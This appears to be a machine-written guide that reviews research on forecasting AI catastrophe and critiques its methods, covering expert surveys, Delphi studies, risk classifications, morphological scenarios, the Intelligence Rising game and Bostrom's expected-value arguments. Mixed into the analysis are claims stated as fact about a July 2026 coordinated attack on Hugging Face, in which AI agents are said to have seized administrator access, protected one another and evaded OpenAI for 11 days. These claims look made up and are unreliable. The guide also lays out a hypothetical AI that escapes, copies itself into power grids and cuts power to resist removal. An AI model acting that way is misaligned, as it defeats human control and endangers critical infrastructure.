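*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version, begins its highlights with the one-in-ten chance that AI would outperform humans at 90% of tasks within the decade. The word "displacement" goes further than the preprint's questions, which were about what AI would be able to do. An employer may keep a worker whom AI could replace, because of the law, the cost or the customers.

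The 2018 survey also shows how much the method of pooling answers can change a date. For one system that can do 99% of tasks, the median date for a 50% chance was 50 years away, but the mean was 106 years because a few people gave very distant dates. Fifteen respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers read as "never" and apparently left out of the calculations. Leaving out these answers makes the forecasts look earlier. A median could have included them, since it only requires knowing that they come after all the others.

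Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates than the other respondents and were more certain of them. The preprint reports a response rate of 50.6% at that conference and 37.5% at the other two, but its own counts give 37.5% and 41.6% respectively. The discrepancy doesn't affect the forecasts, but a reader who used the printed rates to judge selection bias would think that attendees of the human-level AI conference were more likely to respond than the others, when they were slightly less likely to.

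AI has advanced faster than most of these forecasts implied. By late 2026, AI systems converse fluently, have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but such proofs are surely work of that standard. If the Turing test means ordinary conversation, AI seems to have passed it well before the 2040 median. This is only mildly surprising, because a straight line between the 2009 group's 10% and 50% dates gives a probability of about 22% by 2026.

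Some of the experts' comments have proved more accurate than their predicted dates. One expert in 2009 predicted that AI might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing, without becoming as intelligent as a child. The group was less accurate about funding. Most thought that even $100 billion a year would make little difference, and several thought it would slow research down. Baum's takeover paper, however, attributes the main advances in AI largely to companies' spending on hardware and software.

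The 2018 forecasts are harder to check, because nobody has a list of all paid tasks. The median respondent's figures imply that AI should be able to do about half of them by now. Whether it can do that depends largely on how one counts physical work. AI Impacts lists the survey's dates for human-level AI as 2046, 2074 and 2117, which match the pooled forecast for one system able to do 99% of tasks. Using the 90% scenario instead would give a median of 2043, 31 years earlier, from the same respondents.

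For the third study in the journal, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts how to forecast AI, not when it would arrive. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the preprint of an article the journal published in 2021, describes this Delphi study, which aimed to set a research agenda. The researchers invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered four open questions and 12 rated the items on the resulting list from 1 to 5. The experts rated how to validate forecasts as the most important question (4.62 on average), followed by how to make forecasts useful to decision makers (4.54). Among methods, they rated combinations of statistics and judgement highest (4.52).

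Calibration training ranked last among the methods, with a score of 2.79, despite evidence that an hour of it helps. Only seven people rated its importance, so the ranking is uncertain, but it may help explain why so few surveys include any training.

The largest successors to these surveys have appeared elsewhere. The 2023 survey in the table came out in a computer science journal, and its median was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which suggests that respondents' views of the distant future depended heavily on recent news. A more recent study, reported in HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, came from a team at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, two universities and other organisations. The team surveyed nearly 200 economists, AI professionals, policy researchers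 and people with a record of accurate forecasts. One question was about the share of American adults in the labour force, which the government publishes every month, so anyone will be able to check the answers.

That is a better model for a new paper than a question about 99% of human tasks. Such a paper could still suit *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, where Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted a "dearth of broader AI forecasting studies" in 2020, but an author should search the latest volumes before claiming that these studies are still scarce.

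### The argument over method

Researchers have debated alternatives to elicitation for quantifying existential risks in two of the five journals. *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, *Risk Analysis*, 2013) compared simple elicitation with several more elaborate methods. In one, an assessor states how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction, and a formula combines the results. In another, experts imagine extinction scenarios before they give a probability.

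Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods by nine criteria. Two were the effort required of the experts and of whoever runs the study. Four were how well a method models extinction, whether it can use scientific estimates of contributing events, how transparent it is and how accurate it has been in other fields. The last three were its standing with academics, its usefulness to policy makers and how easily a layperson can follow it. Tonn and Stiefel recommended combining the methods, and suggested showing all the results to a panel of experts before asking for an overall judgement.

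Beard, Rowe and Fox, writing in *Futures*, reduced the criteria to four and rated ten methods on each. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles what nobody knows. Accessibility means a small research group can afford the method, and utility means the results help people set policy. "Enhanced elicitation" in the table covers training, better interviewing and methods such as Delphi.

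| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
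| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it, so it can represent dependence that a simple fault tree leaves out. Large-scale models had the best ratings overall, but nobody has a model of AI takeover comparable to a climate model. Enhanced elicitation therefore looks attractive among the methods available to authors writing about AI, and Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods in place of the usual AI surveys. The ratings are the team's informal judgements, so a one-step difference shouldn't decide which method to use.

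They endorsed most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations but rejected the final panel. They argued that showing experts the results of every method would blend different perspectives into one, could introduce bias, and would make a study so expensive that researchers might not start it. They preferred to let authors choose the method that fits their purpose and resources.

Baum replied in the same journal later in 2020, accepting the evaluation as a valuable contribution and building on it in three ways. He first noted that it dealt with probability but contained little about severity. The probability of an existential catastrophe from some event is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability of the event and P2 is the probability that, if it happens, the harm is at least as bad as the collapse of civilisation. If experts agree that AI has a 5% chance of gaining control of the world's electricity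 and weapons, and that this would have a 40% chance of causing collapse, the probability of catastrophe is 2%. But if a survey asks only about "AI takeover", some of these experts may answer 5% and others 2%, even though they agree on both probabilities.

The second point was that the best methods are also the hardest to implement, which is how Baum summarises the reply in his list of *Publications*. The third was that decision makers only sometimes need a probability, so researchers should ask which decision an estimate would support before they produce it.

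Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, conceded the trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but added that researchers could easily improve on both because many existing studies skip steps that take almost no effort. An author who already has 20 experts on a call can ask for their reasons and ranges as well as a single number. Baum is right that more rigour takes more effort in well-run studies, but much of the literature has not reached that point.

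They questioned his use of "existential catastrophe", which can either just describe an event or also judge how bad it is. If "collapse" includes the loss of whatever made civilisation valuable, two experts may give different probabilities because they value different things. This is another reason to ask about deaths and loss of control in a takeover survey, and to leave "existential" out of the questions.

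The two sides started further apart on whether probabilities are needed. Beard and colleagues had originally argued that people can't set priorities among existential risks, or trade one off against another, without quantifying them. In their reply, they said they broadly agreed with Baum and stressed that the right kind of claim depends on context, which is closer to his view but doesn't quite give up their original argument. Either view can be right, depending on the reader. A foundation that divides its money between AI and pandemics needs some idea of how likely each catastrophe is. A regulator choosing between two safeguards against takeover may only need to know which removes more of the risk, as in the revised abstract for *Risk Analysis* above.

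### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no takeover happens by 2040, a forecast of 10.7% scores 0.011 and one of 2.0% scores 0.0004, but one outcome isn't enough to tell which forecaster had the better judgement.

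Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee therefore included four questions about the next three years or so, two of them about when self-driving cars would be available. They couldn't score all the answers in time for the preprint, so they separated out the 41 of 157 experts who had given a probability of 0% or 100%, because they thought nobody should be certain about the future without inside information. The results were inconclusive, but it is worrying that so many people forecasting into the next century claimed to be certain about the next three years.

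An author can also give more weight to experts who do well on such questions. Roger Cooke's "classical" method does this and has outperformed simple averages in several studies. However, Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how far success on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Even "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, did much worse on events more than 12 months ahead. An author can use short-term questions to identify bad forecasters of AI takeover more reliably than good ones.

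Simple arithmetic can also show that a forecast is bad. Respondents to the 2018 survey saw a graph in which the computation used to train leading AI systems doubled every 3.5 months, and were asked how likely this was to continue. The pooled probability that it would last ten years was above 75%. Ten years of such growth is about 34 doublings, or growth of roughly 20 billion times. If a training run cost $1 million at the start and computation became 100 times cheaper, a run at the end would cost about $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

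The respondents knew a great deal about AI, but many of them evidently hadn't done this calculation. An interviewer could have shown them the $200 trillion figure and asked whether they wanted to revise their answers. The survey results are also reported more precisely than such answers can support, and rounding the pooled dates to the nearest five years would have lost nothing. The preprint gives them to a hundredth of a year (less than four days), for events that its respondents placed decades away.

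## Writing scenarios and conceptual arguments for Futures and Foresight

An author can write about AI catastrophe for *Futures* or *Foresight* without offering a probability or date. On some questions, a number would settle little. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), some experts consider losing control of AI within several years implausible, while others consider it likely. A paper without measured data can classify dangers, explore how events might unfold, or argue from premises to a conclusion. Referees have no dataset to check, so the author has to justify the categories, explain the choice of scenarios, or make clear which premise a critic would have to reject.

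### Classifications

Most research on catastrophe follows one danger at a time from its cause to mass death. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead describes each catastrophe along three dimensions: the critical system that breaks, the way the harm spreads around the world, and people's failure to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disturbance could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In the paper's example, an asteroid hits because nobody can deflect it, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and food production collapses for lack of sunlight.

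Each dimension has broad groups. Critical systems range from physical and cellular systems to ecological and "sociotechnological" ones, such as food supply and health care. Harm can spread through natural processes, through human networks, or through replicators (things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms). Prevention can fail in individuals, between individuals, in institutions, or beyond any single institution.

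Avin and colleagues sort eight dangers, including weaponised AI, by the system they affect and how they spread. They leave the third dimension out of their tables because it would split each danger into many smaller scenarios, but an author could still analyse a single AI scenario along all three. For example, an AI agent might escape from a company, copy itself into the computers that control electricity grids in 40 countries, and cut the power whenever operators try to remove it.

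| Part of the scheme | In this scenario | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Electricity fails first, then water, hospitals and food | Manual grid controls, emergency stocks |
| Spread | The agent copies itself over the internet | Grid controls with no internet connection |
| Individual failure | An engineer dismisses an alarm | A second person checks every alarm |
| Interpersonal failure | Colleagues talk each other out of reporting it | Anonymous reporting |
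| Institutional failure | The monitoring team answers to the managers who want an early release | Independent monitoring |
| Failure beyond institutions | No government can order a shutdown abroad | An agreement on who may order one |

The first two rows would look much the same for a worm written by criminals, and a solar storm could also cause the power cuts in the first. Manual controls would help in all three cases, so they may be worth buying even for a government that doubts an AI will ever escape. Avin and colleagues make the same case for foods that grow without sunlight, which would help after an asteroid impact, a huge eruption or a nuclear war. They add that a measure's usefulness against several dangers doesn't determine its priority by itself, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter.

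They also suggest using the scheme to identify which specialists a research team needs and to draw attention to combinations nobody has studied. The broad groups alone give 84 combinations of system, spread and failure. The whole article is seven pages long, so a useful classification can be short.

The scheme works less well for a danger that adapts. A solar storm won't respond when operators install manual controls, but an AI might look for a way around them. A gradual takeover is also hard to classify, because nothing breaks in the ordinary sense if the AI systems in charge run the grid perfectly. An author could count human self-government as a critical system, since the definition refers to survival in humanity's "current form", but would have to defend that choice.

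*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018), also published in *Futures*, looks for weaknesses in society before dangers. It expresses existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the outside source of harm, the vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, and the exposure is the contact between them. An earthquake is a risk only where buildings that could collapse stand in an earthquake zone. In the grid scenario, the AI is the hazard, the lack of manual controls is a vulnerability, and the internet connection is an exposure.

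They divide vulnerabilities into four kinds. Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food. The other three correspond to legal ideas of fault: omission, such as having no defence against asteroids; negligence, such as security flaws built into widely used computer chips; and intent, such as an intelligence service finding a flaw in infrastructure software and keeping it secret for later use. These distinctions are useful to lawyers because they separate vulnerabilities that a law can address, such as the hoarding of software flaws, from those it can't, such as the need for food.

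Under the formula, a catastrophe can also happen without a large hazard. Suppose one large hazard has a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring this century and would certainly end civilisation, and that the century will also bring 1,000 small shocks, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting a fatal chain of failures. Together, the small shocks carry a risk of about 1%, a thousand times that of the large hazard. Halving society's vulnerability to them would reduce the total risk far more than eliminating the large hazard.

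Liu and colleagues conclude that an AI catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence. AI surveillance might stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a dictatorship find its opponents, or reveal hidden nuclear weapons and so weaken deterrence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theories of control in engineering and management. It also distinguishes between levels of control. For example, a hospital might lose control of its scheduling software while its director could still switch it off.

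The weakness of the Liu paper is its treatment of AI, which appears in all three parts of the formula. The text describes AI as a technology that poses hazards, one table lists misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability, and another lists AI alongside nuclear power as an exposure. An author who copied this could count the same danger three times. Liu and colleagues accept that their approach makes responses harder to design, and that attempts to reduce one vulnerability can create another.

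*Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, by Baum and 13 co-authors, appeared in the 2019 *Foresight* issue and classifies the futures civilisation could have over millions or billions of years. Civilisation might stay much as it is, suffer catastrophes, change radically through technology, or expand beyond Earth. Häggström and Rhodes note that a future can combine these outcomes. An AI takeover, for example, could be both a catastrophe and a technological transformation. Baum and his co-authors doubt that civilisation can stay as it is for that long, partly because of slow astronomical changes.

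The practical implications depend on the reader's ethics. Suppose one programme would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction, and another would certainly save 20 million lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the first programme saves 8 million lives on average, so the second is better. If another 800 billion people who might live later also count, the first saves about 808 million on average and is better. The paper doesn't choose between these ethical views, so a funder who hasn't already chosen one won't learn which programme to support.

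### Scenarios built from a survey

Scenario writers need a reason for choosing one course of events over another. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) tried to provide one in *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence* by using general morphological analysis. This method divides a problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions of each, and searches for combinations that fit together. Their 14 dimensions included how quickly AI advances, who builds it and how well governments control it. The paper gives the number of conditions as 47 in the text, but lists 46 in the results table. Taking one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 possible futures.

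To narrow these down, Kilian and colleagues asked people to rate the impact and likelihood of every condition. They approached university groups, safety teams at AI companies, machine-learning researchers, and analysts in defence and intelligence. They also recruited on alignment forums and at existential-risk conferences. They received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. Some respondents found the impact questions too speculative. Ratings from people who reported only basic knowledge were more scattered than those from self-described experts.

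On a scale up to 100, respondents gave the highest impact ratings to a very fast rise in AI capability (88), an AI arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). They thought it likely that the United States or Europe would develop advanced AI first (78) and that AI would pursue goals its makers didn't intend (74). They rated a network of many limited AI systems (66) as more likely than a single general system (51).

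Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition separately, so these ratings show how plausible each one seemed by itself. They aren't probabilities, although the article often calls them percentages. Respondents rated the arrival of advanced AI within 20 years at 42, in 20 to 40 years at 66, and later at 43. These ratings total 151, but the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes can't total more than 100%.

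The team then made this worse by pairing the conditions and averaging their ratings. General AI had a likelihood rating of 51 and a competitive race to build it had 55, so the pair received 53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed 51%, and it would be 28% if the two were independent. The error grows as a scenario adds conditions. A scenario of 14 independent conditions, each with a 55% chance, has an average of 55% but only about a 0.02% chance of coming true.

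Kilian and colleagues kept 1,120 pairs after removing duplicates and contradictions. That is odd, because 46 conditions can form only 1,035 different pairs. They then used a clustering program to group pairs with similar ratings and arrived at four scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | Advanced AI arrives | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, research slows and cyberattacks increase | After 2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
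| Accelerating Change | AI companies gain power over states, and institutions can't keep up | 2042–2062 | One of the more plausible futures |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many limited AI systems connect and become capable together | 2042–2062 | Low impact, moderate likelihood |
| Emergence | During an arms race, an AI outside the West advances suddenly and seeks power | Before 2042 | Very high impact, somewhat unlikely |

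The analyst chooses the number of groups in this method, so Kilian and colleagues could just as well have produced six futures. The program also grouped low ratings together and high ratings together, so the contrast between a mild future and a terrible one is partly a result of the sorting.

The scenarios still have some value, because readers can use them without believing the ratings. The coordinated attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles Shadow Intelligent Networks more than the other three scenarios. It came 16 years before the earliest date in that scenario, and the agents were much more capable than it assumes. But a company that had read the scenario in 2023 might have thought to watch for communication between agents. For a *Futures* paper, this practical use is a better defence of the method than the clustering.

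### What a game can show

In a game, the author gives up some control over the story. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise about a race to build AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

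Each turn covers two years. Without knowing the other teams' moves for that turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions, such as offering a treaty or stealing secrets, and divides its research effort among technologies. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by judgement and partly by rolling dice. If a team finishes the most advanced AI, another roll usually determines whether the AI is safe.

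The facilitators describe twelve recurring patterns. Teams spied on each other constantly. Companies lectured governments about safety and then neglected it themselves. The side that was behind often attacked before the leader could launch its AI. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team usually broke them. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the choice to delay their AI over safety concerns, and no team took it. Games went better when states cooperated, or when everyone paused before the last stage of development.

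Many of these patterns follow from the game's rules, so they are not necessarily forecasts. When several teams finish an advanced AI, each rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If each team had an 80% chance of success, three teams would all succeed only 51% of the time. The designers also wrote the game so that companies cause problems unless governments act early, which makes the finding that governments react too slowly weak evidence about real governments.

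The players and facilitators also introduce biases. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Five took place at conferences of Effective Altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. Players, mostly from Europe and the United States, tended to portray China as careful about safety, which shows how they imagine China. The three facilitators had also helped design the game and write the paper. They completed report forms for only 17 of the games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. A fourth author, who had run none of the games, led the sessions in which the facilitators compared their lessons.

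A game can still reveal a gap in a plan. In several games, a careful safety effort failed because the losing side started a war, expecting the winner to impose its values on the world. Someone drafting a real treaty can learn from this to protect the country that comes second. One plausible game is enough to show this, no matter how often the problem arises. The teams also refused to delay, even though many players already knew the dangers. This is interesting, but players lose nothing if an imaginary world ends, and some may have wanted to see what would happen.

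To learn what causes a pattern, researchers would have to change one rule and keep the rest. They could run 20 games with treaty inspectors and 20 without, assigning groups at random. If a team broke the treaty in eight games with inspectors and 16 without, inspectors probably reduce violations among players like these. Avin (2024), one of the game's creators, considers role-plays and similar exercises perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, provided they are realistic and use data. A controlled comparison would be a good way to provide that data.

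### The AI arguments in the 2019 *Foresight* issue

These papers draw on neither a survey nor a game. Häggström's paper examines a theory of what a superintelligent AI would want, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed. It has two main premises. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI might care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that AIs with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. If both are true, even a harmless-sounding goal could lead an AI to compete with humans.

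Häggström challenges the theory in four ways:

- Some goals undermine themselves. A superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid won't stay superintelligent for long.
- A goal may lose its meaning as the AI learns more physics, a problem that the physicist Max Tegmark raised. "Keep humans happy" depends on everyday ideas that have no obvious definition in terms of particles.
- If moral truths exist, and understanding them is enough to motivate anyone, a very intelligent AI couldn't keep an evil goal.
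- Humans have muddled and changeable motives, so intelligent machines may not have one fixed final goal either.

Häggström doesn't think any of these is decisive, and a supporter of the theory has good answers to the first three. The theory requires only that many dangerous goals be possible, so a few self-defeating ones don't matter. An AI whose goal has lost its meaning could be unpredictable and still dangerous. An AI might also understand morality perfectly and not care about it.

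The point about human motives is harder to answer. Kilian and colleagues describe a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to hoard objects, much as instrumental convergence predicts. The July 2026 agents seized administrator access, which also fits the theory. But they made sacrifices for one another, which doesn't fit an AI with one selfish goal, though a goal shared by the whole group could explain it. The theory seems more reliable about the means AIs seek than about how simple and coherent their goals are.

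Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses humanity within days or weeks. They distinguish intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from techne, the ability to solve problems using tools and other technology. Human intelligence has changed little in recorded history, while techne has grown enormously. Techne also varies more between people than intelligence does. An AI that has overtaken the least capable people would therefore still be far behind the most capable, and human organisations would have time to control it.

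The best reply is that human techne grew slowly for reasons that don't apply to software. An apprentice needs years to learn a trade, but a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. The agents of July 2026 built on one another's tools within days. But machines still depend on chip factories, power stations and slow laboratory experiments. Progress since GPT-4's planning failures in 2023 has also taken years, not weeks, as Jebari and Lundborg expected.

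Their conclusion about control looks weaker, since OpenAI took 11 days to notice what the July agents were doing. A ten-year transition can still include many events that are over before managers notice them, so evidence against an explosion is not evidence that people will stay in control.

Yampolskiy argues from the history of AI systems, which have repeatedly failed at the tasks they were built for. He expects failures to become more frequent and serious as AI spreads. The owner of an ordinary program can repair it after a failure, but a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to repair anything. AI safety would therefore require a perfect record, which Yampolskiy thinks is unachievable because no security system is perfect.

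A list of failures leaves out the successes. If companies use AI a thousand times more and failures rise tenfold, each use has become a hundred times safer. The claim that every system eventually fails also depends on how quickly safety improves. With a constant 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance over a century is 63%. If the annual chance halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 18%, however long civilisation lasts, though that would still be a terrible risk.

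Yampolskiy was right that failures would become more serious. An attack on another company's servers is worse than a chatbot that insults people, which was a typical failure in the 2010s. But a longer list of incidents doesn't show whether failures have become more common per use. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy went further and argued that the AI control problem has no solution, so people can make AI safer but never completely safe. This argument doesn't depend on incident counts, but it makes the gap between "safer" and "safe" seem more important than it may be, since a government would care a great deal whether the remaining risk was 18% or 0.1%.

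In his paper, Miller argues that evidence of two existential risks can be better news than evidence of one. The first risk is the "great filter", which is whatever prevents lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Astronomers see no such civilisations, so a filter must exist, and if it comes late, it probably lies in humanity's future. The second risk is an unfriendly superintelligent AI. According to the abstract in *Foresight*, the two are "anti-correlated". An AI that destroyed its makers would presumably spread through space, so it can't be what keeps space looking empty. A late filter would probably stop humanity before it built such an AI.

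An example with invented numbers shows how the conclusion can follow. There are 800 civilisations like ours. Unfriendly AI will destroy 80 of them, a late filter will destroy another 80, and 640 will survive. Each civilisation has one institute that studies both dangers. Half the institutes are reliable and warn only of real dangers. The rest are careless and toss a coin to decide whether to warn of each danger.

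Suppose an institute warns about AI but not about a filter. Forty reliable institutes do this, all in civilisations that AI will destroy. So do 100 careless ones, 80 of them in civilisations that will survive. The chance of survival is therefore 80 out of 140, or 57%. Now suppose the institute warns about both dangers. Reliable institutes never do this, because at most one danger is real. All 100 institutes that do are careless, and 80 of them are in civilisations that will survive. The second warning raises the estimated chance of survival from 57% to 80% because it shows that the institute is careless.

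The result depends on both warnings coming from the same source. Suppose instead that each civilisation has two separate institutes, one for each danger. Each has a 90% chance of giving a warning if its danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, and their errors are independent. An AI warning alone then leaves a 47% chance of survival, and adding a filter warning reduces it to 31%, even though at most one of the dangers can be real.

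A critic can also deny that the risks exclude each other. An AI might destroy its makers and then break down, or have no interest in leaving its planet. AI would then be a late filter itself, and evidence for one danger would support the other. AI research might show how likely this outcome is, but not whether it has happened elsewhere. Miller's argument is much more useful as a warning to anyone who adds up the conclusions of one very pessimistic researcher than as a reason for optimism.

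### Why these papers fail

With 15 million combinations available, an author can find a scenario to support almost any policy. For example, a scenario in which a terrorist downloads a powerful AI model supports keeping such models secret, while one in which a company uses its secret model to seize power supports publishing them. Both are possible, so neither shows which policy is better. An author can reduce this problem by stating the selection rule before writing the scenarios and by including the one in which the recommended policy does worst. In the rules for the 2009 extinction issue, Goux-Baudiment at least told readers what the scenario excluded.

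Authors can also let other people choose some of the scenarios. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on one approach and needs more varied methods, including democratic deliberation. A *Futures* author could ask a group of citizens to pick half the scenarios. They might pick one that experts consider impossible, but the paper can then explain why experts rule it out, which will inform readers who had the same worry.

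A classification fails when its categories don't affect any decision. Suppose a paper divides AI takeovers into fast and slow and recommends more safety research for both. The author could delete the categories without changing the advice. They would be worth keeping if a fast takeover called for automatic shutdown systems and a slow one for limits on replacing human officials. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives expert estimates of severity for each category of AI risk, and ranks dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation as the most severe. These estimates help with setting priorities, although money may do more good against a less severe risk that is cheap to reduce.

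Papers are hardest to improve when no observation could count against them. For example, "Every AI system will eventually fail" is compatible with any number of safe years. An author could predict instead that serious failures per million hours of use will rise until 2030, which incident records could contradict. Jebari and Lundborg would clearly be wrong if an AI went from the level of an average engineer to outperforming the largest engineering companies within a month. Someone who believes in moral truth could predict that more intelligent AIs will refuse harmful goals more often, even when nobody has trained them to refuse.

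Miller's argument offers less opportunity for this, because a direct test would require evidence from another civilisation. Researchers making such arguments can at least remove one assumption at a time and recalculate the result, as with the two institutes above.

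## Making a policy case in Global Policy

A *Futures* paper can end with a possibility worth thinking about, but *Global Policy* expects a paper to recommend what somebody should do. Its *Editorial Statement & Background* lists companies and international bodies among the readers the journal hopes to influence. A paper on AI catastrophe needs to identify a problem that no country can solve alone, an actor able to respond, and policy implications that this actor could act on.

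### What the editors ask for

A problem can exist in many countries without being global in this sense. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in 50 countries, each government can regulate it at home. But if a company in one country releases a model that criminals use to attack hospitals in another, the second country has no power over the release.

Global Policy's *Editorial Statement* (2014) is older but describes policymakers in more detail. It counts companies, professions, campaign groups and regional blocs as policymakers alongside states. It also stresses that these actors have very unequal power, and that countries such as Brazil, India and China often have their own ideas of global order. A paper that calls on "the international community" to regulate AI ignores both points. The author should explain why the few countries with leading AI companies would accept limits, and why the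 others would accept rules they had little part in writing.

In 2014, *Global Policy* also accepted short survey articles that mapped a field. Its current list omits them and calls for policy analyses with up-to-date data and only "nudges" to theory, so an overview of AI governance now needs its own argument. The journal is most explicit about recommendations in its early-career series, where each Policy Insight should include three to five "actionable" ones but doesn't have to contribute to theory.

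Three of the four papers discussed below have a list of policy implications directly under the abstract, and a busy official may read nothing else. "States should cooperate on AI safety" is too vague for anyone to act on. "Governments that license AI developers should send each other incident reports within three days" is more useful because it names an actor, an action and a deadline.

### Bostrom's sum

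In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues from expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A policy that cuts the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 100 million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

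The sum depends on Bostrom's stated ethical view that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. From this he derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

He then repeats the calculation for minds that run on computers, with at least 10⁵² possible lives. He gives this figure a 1% chance of being right and assumes a risk reduction of only 10⁻²⁰. He values the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his own inputs give 10³⁰. The error understates his case, so it doesn't hurt the argument, but it is odd that a policy estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing the conclusion. With futures this large, almost any estimate would outweigh every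 ordinary benefit, and an official has good reason to be suspicious of that.

Critics can first reject the ethical claim that future people count. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 80 lives in expectation. Bostrom's supporters reply that someone's birth date is a poor reason to ignore their interests. Many people would agree, but a finance ministry is unlikely to settle the question.

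The calculation also assumes that humanity survives everything else for a billion years. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10–20% for the total existential risk this century are fairly typical. If the risk were 10% every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, there would be 10¹⁰ future lives, and the same policy would save 100 of them. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection at length. The usual reply is that the danger is temporary, because a civilisation that gets through the next few centuries will be much safer. This forecast may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

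Nobody can measure a change in risk of 10⁻⁸ or be sure of its direction. If a policy has a 51% chance of reducing the risk by that amount and a 49% chance of increasing it by the same amount, the expected gain falls from 100 million lives to 2 million. If the percentages are reversed, the expected result is a loss of 2 million lives.

Bostrom's own discussion of error makes this worse. He points out that an analysis that finds a tiny risk may contain a hidden flaw. If the analysis puts a disaster at one in a billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is, the true risk is about one in a million. He uses the point to warn against dismissing small risks, but it applies equally to small reductions in risk. His best answer, in the policy implications, is to suggest that research on the risks and possible responses may be the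 most cost-effective step for now.

In *Existential security*, also published in *Global Policy*, Hobson (2023) makes the political objection that this literature contains an unexamined wish to protect and an implicit preference for order, and cites Bostrom's later work as an example. A government that believed the sum could use it to justify almost any emergency power. Bostrom does say that maxipok isn't absolute and that other moral ends exist, but an author who proposes a powerful regulator should still say who could overrule it.

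Most authors don't need to mention the 10¹⁶ lives. Even a government with no view on future generations would be interested in the programme in the earlier example, which removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction. The argument then depends on the evidence for the 1-in-1,000 figure, which a referee can examine. Bostrom's article is also a weak model because it calls for "collective wisdom" and a strong coordinated response but doesn't say which institution should organise that response.

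### Openness then and now

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) is a more useful model for policy authors because it divides a vague question into narrower ones with different answers. Developers can be open about their source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and openness about each has different effects.

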